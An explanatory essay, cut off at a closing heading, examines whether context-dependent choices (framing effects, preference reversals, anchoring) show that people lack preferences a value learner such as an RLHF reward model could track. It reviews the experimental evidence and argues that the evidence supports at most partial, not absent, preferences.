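# The argument that context-sensitive choice leaves no human preferences worth tracking

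## Preferences, frames and what a value learner tries to track

Which of two options people favor often depends on how the question is worded, what order the options come in, or whether they are asked to choose or to name a price. Psychologists have collected such cases since the late 1960s. Many now think that people often construct a preference as they answer, whereas economists had pictured them looking up one they already had. Some go further and conclude that no preferences underlie the choices at all.

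The conclusion matters for artificial intelligence because of value learning, which means inferring what an AI system should pursue from human choices, ratings or statements. For instance, chatbot developers show people pairs of answers, record which one each person picks, and train the system on those picks. If the picks don't reflect any preferences, it is hard to say what the developers are inferring.

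### Preferences and orderings

A preference is a comparative attitude in which a person ranks one option above another, all things considered. Wanting is different, since a person can want both tea and coffee without ranking them. Someone who likes the taste of coffee better may still prefer tea if she also cares about sleeping tonight, because a preference takes into account everything that matters to her.

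Choice is also distinct from preference. A customer who prefers coffee will order tea if she wrongly believes that the coffee machine is broken. Her order is evidence about her preference, but interpreting it requires knowing something about her beliefs.

Standard economic theory assumes that people's preferences are complete and transitive, two conditions that the psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, calls fundamental to theories of utility. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent. Someone who can neither rank two job offers nor call them equally good has incomplete preferences. Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers one option to a second, and the second to a third, also prefers the first to the third. For example, a diner who prefers soup to salad and salad to pasta also prefers soup to pasta.

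Suppose she preferred pasta to soup instead. A waiter could charge her a few cents to swap her pasta for salad, a few more to swap the salad for soup, and a few more to swap the soup for pasta. She would end up with her original dish and less money. Economists call this a money pump, and it is a common argument for transitivity.

If the diner meets both conditions, one can give each dish a number, called its utility, so that she prefers dish A to dish B exactly when A has the higher number. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman point out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) that the value of each option then does not depend on what else is on offer. A value learner typically looks for such utilities.

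### Frames and the two invariance principles

A frame is the wording, question format, order or default used to present a choice, and it can change while the options stay the same. A surgeon can frame the same fact in two ways, by telling a patient that 90 of 100 people survive an operation or that 10 of 100 die.

Two principles state that frames should make no difference. Description invariance requires that a preference not depend on how the options are described. Procedure invariance requires that it not depend on how it is elicited, so asking people to choose between two bets should yield the same order as asking them to price each one. According to Tversky and Kahneman, theorists usually assume description invariance without stating it as an axiom. Theorists had already given up other conditions, including transitivity, when those conditions conflicted with how people choose. Tversky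 and Kahneman argue that they cannot do the same with invariance, because a theory of rational choice without it would lack something essential.

Slovic explains procedure invariance by comparing it to weighing objects. To find the heavier of two parcels, one can put them on opposite sides of a pan balance, or weigh each on a sliding scale and compare the readings. The first method resembles choosing between two options, and the second resembles setting a price on each. The two weighing methods agree about which parcel is heavier, but choosing and pricing often disagree about which option a person prefers.

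Take a woman who faces a safe bet H and a long shot L. Asked to choose, she picks H. Asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each bet, she says $4 for H and $5 for L. If her prices mean what they appear to mean, she is indifferent between H and $4, and between L and $5. Write ≻ for "she prefers" and ~ for "she is indifferent", and her answers line up like this:

$4 ~ H ≻ L ~ $5 ≻ $4

Transitivity implies that she prefers four dollars to four dollars, which is absurd. One explanation is that her preferences are circular, so they form no ordering. The other is that her prices differ from the sums she would actually trade for the bets. In that case procedure invariance fails, and choosing and pricing give two orderings where the theory requires one.

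Slovic warns that saying she "overpriced" the long shot does not make her choice the true preference and her price the error. There is no independent standard for preferences like the standard weight a shopkeeper can use when two scales disagree. Tversky's report *Decision Under Conflict* (1990) therefore describes such answers with several preference orders, obtained from choosing, pricing or matching one bet to another. The report includes a chapter written with Slovic and Dale Griffin.

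So nobody can read a single ordering off choices that violate the invariance principles. But it does not follow that no ordering exists, just as two bad scales disagreeing about a parcel does not show that the parcel has no definite weight.

### Contexts that change what is at stake

Many changes in choice have nothing to do with frames. A man who takes an umbrella on a wet morning and leaves it at home on a dry one has not reversed a preference, because rain changes what the umbrella does for him. On the wet morning he chooses between staying dry and getting soaked, and on the dry one between carrying an umbrella he doesn't need and having his hands free. His preferences stay the same once we include the weather in the options.

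The argument against preferences relies on a different sort of change, in which the wording, order or response format changes but nothing the person cares about does. Tversky and Kahneman's test for telling the two sorts apart is whether the decision maker, on reflection, would see the two descriptions as the same problem. A patient who sees the survival figure and the death figure side by side will normally agree that they mean the same thing. But if she took the surgeon's cheerful wording as a hint that he recommends the operation, the wording gave her information, and her change of mind looks more like that of the man with his umbrella.

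Without some such test, a theorist could defend invariance against any data by counting the wording as part of the option. "Surgery, described by survivors" and "surgery, described by deaths" would then be two different options, which a patient may rank as she likes. This defense is not worth making, because no two differently worded questions would ever concern the same options, and the answer to one would be no guide to the answer to the next.

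### Three umpires

Tversky and Kahneman compared a change of frame to a change of vantage point in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). If one of two neighbouring mountains looks taller, it should still look taller after the viewer has walked a mile, and a preference should likewise survive a change of frame. The comparison is helpful but slanted, because mountains have heights before anyone looks at them, and people disagree about whether preferences exist before a choice is framed.

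Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler set out the possible positions in 1990 with a baseball story, which Slovic uses to open his article. Three umpires describe how they rule whether a pitch is a ball or a strike. The first says he calls them as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

Tversky and Thaler match each remark to a view of values. Calling pitches as one sees them corresponds to the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people report them as well as they can, perhaps with some bias. Calling them as they are corresponds to the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. The remaining view is that people commonly construct their values as they answer. Tversky and Thaler judged that this view best fitted the research they had reviewed.

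That research counts heavily against the comparison with the multiplication table, because someone who knows that seven times eight is 56 gives the same answer aloud and in writing. The comparison with body temperature is harder to dismiss. A thermometer reads lower under the arm than in the mouth, but a doctor who knows this corrects for the difference rather than concluding that the patient has no temperature. Much of the dispute about value learning is between this view and the view that preferences are constructed.

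The claim that people construct their preferences has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, a person assembles a preference when asked instead of retrieving it from memory, and may or may not still have it afterwards. The stronger form, anti-realism about preferences, is the view that there is no fact about what a person prefers apart from the answer that a given elicitation produces. Taken literally, the umpire's line is anti-realist. Slovic's own statement is milder. He writes that people "often" construct preferences. He has in mind important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar options, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments, so his claim doesn't cover a choice between tea and coffee.

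### Learning from comparisons

Value learners mostly treat preferences as a quantity to be measured, like body temperature. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises this practice. Researchers assume that a person's preferences take the form of a numerical reward or utility, that she acts to get roughly as much of it as she can, and that they can therefore infer the numbers from her behaviour. Because people do not always pick what is best for them, the researchers add some randomness. In the most common model, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the expected utility of the choice and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. She chooses at random when β = 0, and the probability that she chooses the best option approaches 1 as β grows without limit.

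With only two options, a and b, with r(a) and r(b) for their utilities and with β set to 1, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians:

P(a chosen over b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Suppose a chatbot produces a short answer with a score of 2 and a long answer with a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, that a person will pick the short answer. The learner runs this calculation backwards. If people pick the short answer 73 times in 100, it takes the logarithm of 73/27 and gets a gap of about 1. Only the gap matters, because adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability.

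A strength of the model is that data can contradict it. If a rambling answer has a score of 0, people should pick the long answer over it 73 times in 100. They should pick the short answer over it 88 times in 100, because the short answer scores 1 more than the long answer, which scores 1 more than the rambling one. If people actually picked the short answer over the rambling one only 60 times in 100, no set of scores would fit all three comparisons.

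Anyone who uses this formula assumes that the person already has her scores r when she hears the question, and that she answers with some random error. The score r(a) depends only on the option a, and the formula has no term for the wording, the order or the response format. It therefore assumes both invariance principles in probabilistic form, so the chance that she picks a over b must be the same under every frame.

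In an invented example, people pick the short answer 73 times in 100 under one wording and 27 times in 100 under another. If a learner's data contains both wordings equally often but doesn't record which was used, the short answer wins half the time. The learner then gives the two answers the same score, as if people were indifferent, though they are not indifferent under either wording. If three quarters of the questions had used the first wording, the short answer would have won about 62 times in 100, and the estimated gap between the scores would have been close to 0.5. The estimate therefore depends on how many questions somebody happened to write in each wording.

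### What it takes to track something

To track something is to form estimates of it that can be right or wrong. A thermometer tracks a patient's temperature, and a reading of 39 degrees can be mistaken. A woman christening a ship is not tracking anything. She cannot get the name wrong, because whatever she calls the ship becomes its name.

Suppose a learner scores the short answer above the long one. If preferences are like body temperature, that score is correct only if it matches the person's own ranking, and it may be wrong even though the learner's scores fit every choice on record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that, even with a bias towards simpler models, a learner cannot rule out that people are trying to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. This is because reversing the sign of every score and of β in the choice formula leaves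 all the probabilities the same. Almost everyone would say that a learner with the reversed scores had got people badly wrong, which assumes a fact about preference that the choices alone do not settle.

An anti-realist can still say that the learner makes some errors, because on any view there are facts about what people choose. For example, the learner may predict that a person will pick the short answer under a certain wording when she actually picks the long one. But an anti-realist cannot say that the learner could predict every choice correctly under every wording and still be wrong about what the person prefers.

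## The argument from constructed preference, premise by premise

The finding that people often construct preferences is the usual starting point for anyone who thinks that value learners have nothing to be right or wrong about. The argument has six steps:

1. People's choices between the same options vary with wording, order and other features that should not matter.
2. The best explanation is that people construct their preferences when somebody asks for them.
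3. A preference that a person constructs when asked did not exist before she was asked.
4. So there is no earlier preference for anyone to discover.
5. A value learner needs an earlier preference as its target.
6. So a value learner has nothing worth tracking.

Step 4 follows from steps 2 and 3, and step 6 follows from steps 4 and 5. Step 1 supports step 2 but does not entail it, because the best available explanation can still be wrong.

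Anyone who thinks the variation is mostly random error rejects step 2. Some behavioural economists also reject it, because they hold that people have latent preferences that do not depend on context, and that frames bias choices away from them. The economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden have criticised this view.

One reply to step 4 is that a person's preferences can be partly determinate, so that there is an earlier preference to discover on some comparisons but not on others. Some critics of step 5 say that a learner doesn't need an earlier preference on every question and can use robust preferences, which stay the same under every frame in a stated set. Others say that a learner may have something worth tracking even where no preference existed beforehand.

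### From some comparisons to all of them

Someone who accepts the first three steps can draw conclusions of different strengths. The weakest is that a person's ranking of her options is incomplete, which is true if even one pair is unsettled. A stronger conclusion is that she has no preference on a particular question, such as whether to take a safe bet or a long shot. The strongest is that she has no preferences at all, which would mean that until somebody asks, she doesn't prefer five dollars to four or a mild headache to a broken leg.

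The weakest conclusion is that people's orderings may be only partial, because they have many goals that no single scale can measure. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggested this in 1991 and wrote that perhaps "there exists nothing to be maximized". But someone with no single quantity to maximize can still prefer one job to another that has worse pay, longer hours and a ruder boss.

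Evidence for an incomplete ordering does not show that a person has no preferences. Ten options make 45 pairs. If an experimenter finds five pairs on which a woman's choice flips with the frame, he has shown at most that she has no settled preference on those five. He could generalize to the other 40 if he had picked the five at random, but experimenters rarely do. Slovic and his colleague Sarah Lichtenstein had noticed that people attend mainly to the odds when they choose between bets and mainly to the payoffs when they price them, so they designed pairs of bets on which the two methods should disagree. Such pairs are good for testing their idea about how people decide, but poor for estimating how many of a person's preferences depend on the frame.

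The reasoning about these reversals itself relies on a preference. A woman who chooses the safe bet but prices the long shot a dollar higher contradicts herself only if she prefers more money to less, which Slovic takes for granted. Someone who denies that there are any preferences cannot take this for granted, though he might reply that he assumes it only for the sake of argument, to show that belief in preferences leads to absurdity. But the absurdity follows from several assumptions together, including procedure invariance. Dropping any one of them avoids it, and hardly anyone would drop the assumption that people prefer more money to less.

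Step 6 requires the strongest conclusion. If the woman has no preference between the two bets, a learner that scores one above the other is not tracking anything on that question. But the learner can still be right or wrong about whether she would rather keep her money than lose it.

### Computing an answer and inventing one

Step 3 is open to doubt, although it sounds true by definition that a preference someone assembles on Tuesday is not one she had on Monday. Suppose we ask a woman to multiply 17 by 24. She probably has no answer in memory, so she might multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, and add them to reach 408. Although she assembled that answer on the spot, it was the right answer before anyone asked, and she would have been wrong if she had said 398.

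Suppose a stranger shows her a cat he has just adopted and asks her to name it. She says "Biscuit". If they had met outside a bookshop instead of a bakery, she might have said "Dickens". She assembled this answer on the spot too, but nothing made "Biscuit" the right name beforehand, and she couldn't have got it wrong.

When we say that someone's answer did not exist before the question, we may mean that she had not stored it in memory, which is true both of a sum she works out when asked and of a name she makes up for a cat. Or we may mean that nothing settled what her answer should be, which is true only of the name. Evidence that people assemble preferences instead of retrieving them shows only that they had not stored them. To show that there was nothing to discover, the argument must also show that nothing settled the answer.

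Tversky and Thaler's comparison with the multiplication table makes this easy to overlook, because most people can work out 17 times 24 even though it isn't in the table they memorized.

The woman's brain and the smell of bread together also settled the cat's name, by causing her to say "Biscuit", but only for that street corner. Outside the bookshop she would have said something else. The sum has the same right answer whether we write it in digits or in words, even if people make more mistakes with words. For a preference to be like the sum, the person's existing attitudes must settle the comparison the same way under every frame.

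People clearly work out some preferences only when asked. A woman looks at two flats that she has never compared. They are alike except that one is cheaper and closer to her office. She prefers that one because she cares about money and her time, but she works this out only when the agent asks.

Suppose instead the cheaper flat saves her $200 a month but adds 20 minutes to her journey each way. Over 20 working days that comes to 800 minutes, or a little over 13 hours, so she would save about $15 per extra hour of travel. If she already values a free hour at well over $15, she can work out that she prefers the closer flat. If nothing about her settles whether a free hour is worth $15, her choice is more like naming a cat, and how the agent words the question may decide it.

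Even when people construct their answers, they may draw on something they already had. In experiments that Slovic published in 1975, participants first adjusted pairs of options until the two were equally attractive. One pair consisted of typists who differed in speed and accuracy. In a later session, participants chose between the options they had matched. They tended to take the option that was better on the more important dimension, such as the more accurate typist, whereas random choices would have split about evenly. Procedure invariance fails here, since the matching implied indifference and the choices did not. But the choices follow a pattern, probably because participants already thought accuracy mattered more than speed. That view is not yet a preference between two particular typists, because it leaves open how much extra speed would make up for a few more errors.

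### How to tell which kind a preference is

If a preference is like the answer to a multiplication problem, different ways of reaching it should agree. People who multiply 17 by 24 using different methods may make different mistakes at first, but they all get 408 if they check their work carefully enough.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, list several signs of a genuine preference. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains chatbots on people's picks and ratings.) A genuine preference tends to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings. It also predicts what the person does and fits with her related attitudes. A preference that someone works out on the spot can have all of these signs. Therefore, these signs don't distinguish retrieved preferences from computed ones, but they can help to separate both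 from invented answers. This second distinction is more useful for a value learner, which doesn't need to determine whether a person had her answer stored.

Consistency over time is weak evidence by itself. A woman who named the cat Biscuit will probably still say "Biscuit" next week, because she remembers. The same worry applies to some experiments that eliminated preference reversals. According to Slovic, economists finally did this in markets where participants made repeated decisions, received feedback and faced harsh penalties for inconsistency. The participants may have worked out what they had preferred all along, or they may have settled on any consistent set of answers that would stop them losing money. An experimenter could investigate this by randomly assigning people to start either by choosing between the bets or by pricing them. If both groups ended up with the same rankings,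 that would suggest that they were working out what they already preferred. If the rankings still depended on where people had started, it would look more as though they had invented an answer and stuck to it.

It also matters whether the person regards one of her answers as a mistake. The woman who said 398 will retract it once she sees that 17 times 4 is 68, not 58. If an experimenter points out that she chose one bet and put a higher price on the other, she might say that she was focusing on the big prize and forgot how unlikely it was, or she might stand by both answers.

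An anti-realist has a good reply to this. Unlike arithmetic, taste may have no standard of correctness that is independent of people's answers. The rules of multiplication make 398 wrong even if everybody says it. But when the woman says that the prize dazzled her, she is only giving another answer under another frame, in which an experimenter has just pointed out an inconsistency. Agreement between people or methods doesn't supply a standard either, just as Marmalade would not be the correct name for an orange cat even if everyone used it.

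A realist can answer that the standard comes from the person's own attitudes. Because the woman cares about money and time, she would be making a mistake if she took the flat that was both more expensive and farther away. The anti-realist can then say that those attitudes also depend on how somebody asks about them. This is plausible for exactly how much she values a free hour. It is much less plausible that, until someone asks, she has no preference between paying less and paying more for the same flat. Anyone who defends step 4 as a claim about all preferences has to say that every attitude that could settle a comparison depends on how somebody asks about it, and the fact that people's answers to hard questions vary with the frame is not much evidence for that.

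### How far each author goes

If different ways of asking produce different orderings, Slovic asks, how can anyone define preferences, and "in what sense do they exist?" He says that people construct their preferences about important, complex options rather than reading them off a "master list", but he doesn't say that preferences don't exist. People may start from a number and adjust it, go by the most prominent feature, ignore small differences, or recast the problem until one option looks better in every way. Someone who goes by the most prominent feature must already have some idea of what matters to her, or get one from how the question is asked.

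Slovic's advice to practitioners goes further. Economists sometimes survey the public to put a dollar value on clean air or a wetland. Slovic and two colleagues argued that the designers of these surveys should act as architects who build "a defensible expression of value", not as archaeologists who uncover one. For decisions where the right choice is not obvious, Slovic writes, "Truth ultimately resides in the process, rather than in the outcome." Although an anti-realist could have written that sentence, Slovic and his colleagues evidently expected people to come to the surveys with some values, because they recommended eliciting the several dimensions of those values and then combining them.

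Other psychologists took up the comparison with architecture. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, proposed a "building code" for researchers who measure preferences. Simon (2008) mentions the comparison alongside a blunter suggestion, that people invent preferences rather than find them. The two ideas differ, because an architect creates a new building but starts with an existing site and a client's brief.

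Payne and colleagues also hedge, saying that people construct "many expressions of preference" when asked to value something. Bettman, Luce and Payne similarly write in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes* (1998) that consumers often lack "well-defined" preferences, which leaves room for preferences that exist but are poorly defined.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff treats constructing a preference much more like doing a sum. In *Knowing What You Want*, first published in 1980, he, Slovic and Lichtenstein describe it as an article of faith among researchers that people have reasonably well-defined opinions, which careful questioning can bring out. In *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006), the same three psychologists write that people cannot know what they want in all possible situations, and have to construct specific preferences from more basic values.

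A patient may value being able to walk and staying out of hospital without ever having compared two knee operations. When her surgeon asks which she wants, she has to work out a preference from those basic values. Fischhoff and colleagues call this making inferences, and think that people who understand what shapes their inferences have a better chance of "learning what they want". They also warn that advertisers and politicians can get people to convince themselves that they want a product or a candidate. Both remarks assume that people can be wrong about what they want, so Fischhoff and colleagues do not treat a constructed preference as a pure invention. But basic values may not settle every comparison. If one operation offers better movement and the other a shorter stay in hospital, the patient may have no fixed rate at which she would trade movement for days out of hospital.

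Nick Chater, a professor of behavioural science, defends a much stronger view in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018). He writes that nobody in history "has ever been guided by inner beliefs or desires". In his view, the brain improvises each thought, along with the beliefs and desires that seem to explain it. He illustrates this with the heroine of Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*, who throws herself under a train. Readers can readily explain why, although she is fictional and has no motives beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater argues that a real Anna who survived could make up explanations of her own behaviour in the same way, and so could the rest of us.

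The example shows that people can produce explanations with nothing behind them, but not that they always do. A novelist can describe an imaginary street as fluently as a real one, but that doesn't cast doubt on real streets. In an interview, Nautilus' *This Man Says the Mind Has No Depths* (2018), Chater adds that if we ask ourselves the same question in subtly different ways, we will often get flatly contradictory answers. But concluding from this that no answer reflects a real preference again generalizes from some cases to all. The reasoning would also count against beliefs, as Chater accepts, so someone who wants to reject preferences but keep beliefs cannot use it.

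Chater compares the mind to a judge who decides each new case by reinterpreting earlier ones, and says the brain draws on memory traces of its previous thoughts. He doesn't think people behave chaotically, and even in his view, something that exists before the question constrains the answer. If a woman has turned down every job that would have meant moving to another city, she has a set of precedents, and a learner could get them wrong. The neuroscientist Tristan Bekinschtein (2018), reviewing Chater's book, liked the idea that people are always improvising but balked at the claim that they have no desires, motives or fears. One can accept the first without the second, since jazz musicians often improvise over chords that somebody wrote beforehand.

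Ghafouri and colleagues apply the argument to value learning. In their closing discussion they write that "in a lot of domains the preference does not exist before the question", which is step 4 limited to those domains. Elsewhere they say it would be too strong to conclude that elicited preferences are never meaningful. They divide raters' answers into four kinds: non-attitudes, which people give when they have no opinion; constructed preferences; artifacts of a flawed rating task; and genuine preferences, which they recommend using for training. By "constructed" they mean assembled on the spot and unstable across contexts, so a preference formed on the spot but held under every wording would probably count as genuine.

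They see some value in constructed preferences too. If a rater picks one answer over another in 75% of contexts, they say, developers can defend treating this as a weak preference and training on it. Because raters often give the same or similar material very different scores, they conclude that developers should check what the ratings measure rather than abandon RLHF.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that people construct preferences through interaction, including interaction with AI systems, but reject step 5. They distinguish passing wants from goals, long-term commitments and values, and describe values as relatively persistent. They ask developers to attend to how a system changes a person's preferences over time, and whether she would endorse the changes on reflection, instead of trying to find a fixed set of preferences.

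Few authors assert step 6, and none of these does. Chater comes closest to asserting step 4 without restriction, but the lessons he draws from it in the interview are about psychotherapy and self-understanding. A critic can reach step 6 only by combining Chater's claim about all minds with the value learners' assumption that people have their scores before they hear the question.

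## What the experiments show about choices that move and choices that do not

Hardly anyone disputes the argument's first step, that some choices change with the frame. The experiments are more useful for finding out which choices change, how much, and whether they still change once people have had some practice.

### Bets that people choose one way and price the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1973), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, took their bets out of the laboratory and onto the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Slovic gives a typical pair, in which the P bet offers a high probability of a modest win and the $ bet a low probability of a big one:

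- P bet: wins 12 chips 11 times in 12, and loses 24 chips the other time
- $ bet: wins 79 chips twice in 12 times, and loses 5 chips the other ten

Each gambler first chose between a P bet and a $ bet, and later named the lowest price at which he would sell each one. The gamblers chose the two bets about equally often, but they priced the $ bet higher about 88% of the time. Among those who had chosen the P bet, 87% priced the $ bet higher.

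These two percentages are almost the same, so the gamblers who chose the $ bet must also have priced it higher a little under 90% of the time. Knowing which bet a gambler chose therefore barely helps us predict which one he priced higher. If gamblers were reporting a single ranking in both answers, even carelessly, we would expect the answers to be related. Either they had no such ranking for this pair, or the request for a price favoured the $ bet so strongly that it hid the ranking.

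In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding as it applied to economics. They listed 13 criticisms and possible artifacts, including that participants might behave oddly around the psychologists who ran the experiments. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, controlled for the order of the questions and had economists run the sessions. To their surprise, the reversals remained. In 1982, another economist, Robert Reilly, put the money on a desk in front of the participants and found somewhat fewer reversals, but still a substantial number.

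### Circular preferences or mismatched prices

Preference reversals can come from circular preferences or from prices that don't match people's choices. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell these apart. They added a sum of cash as a third option to each pair of bets, and looked at people whose prices for the two bets fell on either side of that sum.

Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $4 and the long shot at $5. She is then asked to choose between each bet and $4.50 in cash. If she prefers the long shot to the cash and the cash to the safe bet, her choices run in a circle. If she takes the cash over the long shot, she has overpriced the long shot, because she asked $5 for something she would give up for less. If she keeps the safe bet when offered the cash, she has underpriced the safe bet.

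People reversed their preferences in 40 to 50% of cases. Only 10% of the reversals were circular, and the other 90% were failures of procedure invariance. Overpricing the long shot accounted for nearly two thirds of the patterns.

*Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) gives two reasons to be careful with this diagnosis. The payment scheme rewarded people only for putting their prices in the right order, so they had no incentive to get the amounts right. And a person's choices may form a cycle at one sum of cash but not at another, so an experimenter who tries only a few sums can miss the cycle.

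In their own first experiment, they inferred prices from choices. They offered 101 people a safe bet, with a 70% chance of £15, and a long shot, with a 30% chance of £40. Each person chose between each bet and each of nine sure sums from £4 to £12, and faced every such choice four times, with other questions in between. If someone took a bet in 16 of its 36 choices, they estimated that she valued it at £7.50, and they added 25p for each further time she took it. Only 10 of the 101 people valued one bet more highly by this measure but chose the other more often when offered the two together.

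When Loomes and Pogrebna asked people for values directly, the usual preference reversals returned strongly. Choices followed regular patterns, and so did stated values, but the two kinds of question seemed to prompt very different ways of thinking. People's choices between bets and cash were mostly consistent, which counts against the claim that they have no orderings at all. However, their prices were also consistent and implied a different ordering.

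A likely reason is that people give more weight to money when they have to give their answer as an amount of money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tested this idea by replacing some of the cash prizes with things like a dinner for two or a week's pass to the local cinemas. Reversals fell from 41% to 24%. The idea also predicts reversals when the options involve no risk. When Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash value on the later one.

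### How close the options were

The expected value of a bet is the average amount it would pay over many plays. For the two casino bets it comes to:

P bet: (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips

$ bet: (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9 chips

So a gambler who cared only about his average winnings would have had no reason to favor either bet. Near-ties like this make it easy to detect even a small difference between how people choose bets and how they price them. A reversal rate of 40 or 50% is therefore weak evidence of how often reversals would occur in pairs drawn at random from the choices people face.

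People may still find one of two bets with equal expected values more attractive, however, and reversals also occur when the expected values differ. Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel (1982) raised the payoffs and gave the two bets different expected values, and still found a substantial proportion of reversals. Lu, Nieznański and Obidziński (2023), in *The Effects of Expected Value and Episodic Memory on Preference Reversals*, varied the size of that difference in an experiment with 64 undergraduates. Reversals tended to become more common as the difference grew, whereas one would expect them to become less common if they happened only when expected values were close. A second experiment, with 86 participants and a different type of reversal, gave equivocal results.

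More importantly, one bet in each pair has the better odds and the other has the bigger prize, so a person has to decide how much prize money to give up for better odds. If she has no fixed rate for that trade, a question that draws her attention to the prize can change her answer, even when the expected values are some way apart. The reversals give us little reason to expect such changes when one bet has both the better odds and the bigger prize.

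This offers only limited reassurance to value learners. A chatbot's two answers to the same question will often be close in quality, or one will be clearer and the other more thorough. Developers who ask people to compare such answers may be collecting many of the comparisons that framing influences most.

### The disease problem and its replications

The best-known framing experiment appears in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people if nobody acted. One program would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the students, 72% chose the certain program.

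Another 155 students read about the same programs described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the first program.

Each student answered only one version, so the experiment did not show any individual student contradicting herself. But 72% chose the certain program under one wording and only 22% under the other, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched from the certain program to the gamble when the wording changed. As with the casino bets, the options have equal expected values, since a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people saves 200 on average.

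The effect has replicated, though it has usually been smaller than in the original study. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which 36 teams repeated a set of well-known psychology experiments, found an effect a little over half the original size. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, tested a version about Covid restrictions on 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020. The share choosing the certain option differed by only about five percentage points between the two wordings, which was not statistically significant.

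Gaines's result is weak evidence that people stop responding to the wording once the problem becomes real to them, because it was unusual among estimates from 2020. He compared it with 11 others. None was as large as the original, but most were at least as large as the Many Labs estimate. *Replicating the "Asian Disease" Framing Paradigm During the 2020 COVID-19 Pandemic*, an international survey of 88,181 people, found a larger effect than in normal times.

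Gaines had also changed the numbers, which may have affected his results. His version about lives saved repeated the figure of 600, which accidentally made it easier to see that the two options had the same expected value. The people in his sample who knew someone who had died of Covid showed a larger gap, about 20 points, although there were too few of them to rule out chance. So the pandemic studies give little support to the idea that people with more at stake are immune to framing.

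A gap of five points and a gap of 50 would both violate description invariance if they were real, but they would have very different consequences for someone who wanted to know what people prefer. As many as 95% of people could give the same answer under both wordings if the gap were five points, but at most half could if it were 50. A small gap doesn't prove that few people switch, because some may switch in the opposite direction and cancel the others out.

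### Lives against money

In the highway problem, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people to choose between two road-safety programs. Program X saved more lives than program Y but cost more per life saved. Slovic reports that 67% chose program X.

Other groups saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the number that would make the programs equally attractive. Suppose someone whose table lacked the cost of program X wrote $40 million. The program's actual cost was $55 million, which made it too expensive by her own figure, so the researchers inferred that she would choose program Y. Only 4% of the inferred choices favored program X.

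If the groups were alike, at least 63% of people would choose the program that saves more lives and then give a figure that favors the cheaper one. The researchers argue that people who have to choose look for a reason, and saving more lives is a good one that is easy to defend. People who have to fill in a number must work out how much a life is worth in dollars, so they give more attention to the cost.

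Irwin and colleagues (1993) found something similar when they asked people to compare cleaner air with a better computer. In 41% of cases, people chose the cleaner air but put a higher cash value on the computer. These people may have had no settled rate for trading one for the other.

### Arbitrary prices that keep their order

An arbitrary number can also affect how much people say they would pay. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed business students products including a cordless keyboard, a trackball and two bottles of wine. They asked each student whether she would buy each item for the last two digits of her social security number in dollars, and then asked for the most she would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered about $56 for the keyboard on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

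Yet nearly all of the students offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the highly rated wine than for the other bottle. In another experiment, the researchers paid people to listen to an unpleasant noise. They first asked some people whether they would do it for 50 cents and others whether they would do it for 10 cents. Those asked about 50 cents later demanded more, but both groups wanted more money for longer noises.

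The researchers called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the first price is arbitrary and people then set their other prices to fit it. They concluded that orderly responses to changes in price or quality don't show that people began with a definite value for the product. That seems right about the dollar amounts. But in the same data, most students seem to have preferred the keyboard to the trackball and the highly rated wine to the other bottle, and people seem to have preferred less noise to more. A student with a high number and a student with a low one would disagree about whether to buy the keyboard for $30, but agree that they would rather have it than the trackball.

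Later experiments have cast doubt on how much the arbitrary number matters. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and none on the prices of lotteries. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List, 2014) reports a replication of the noise experiment in which the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. *Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021), a meta-analysis, found a moderate effect on average. So the social security result is a poor guide to how far an arbitrary number will usually move a price, though some effect probably exists.

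### Choices that hold still

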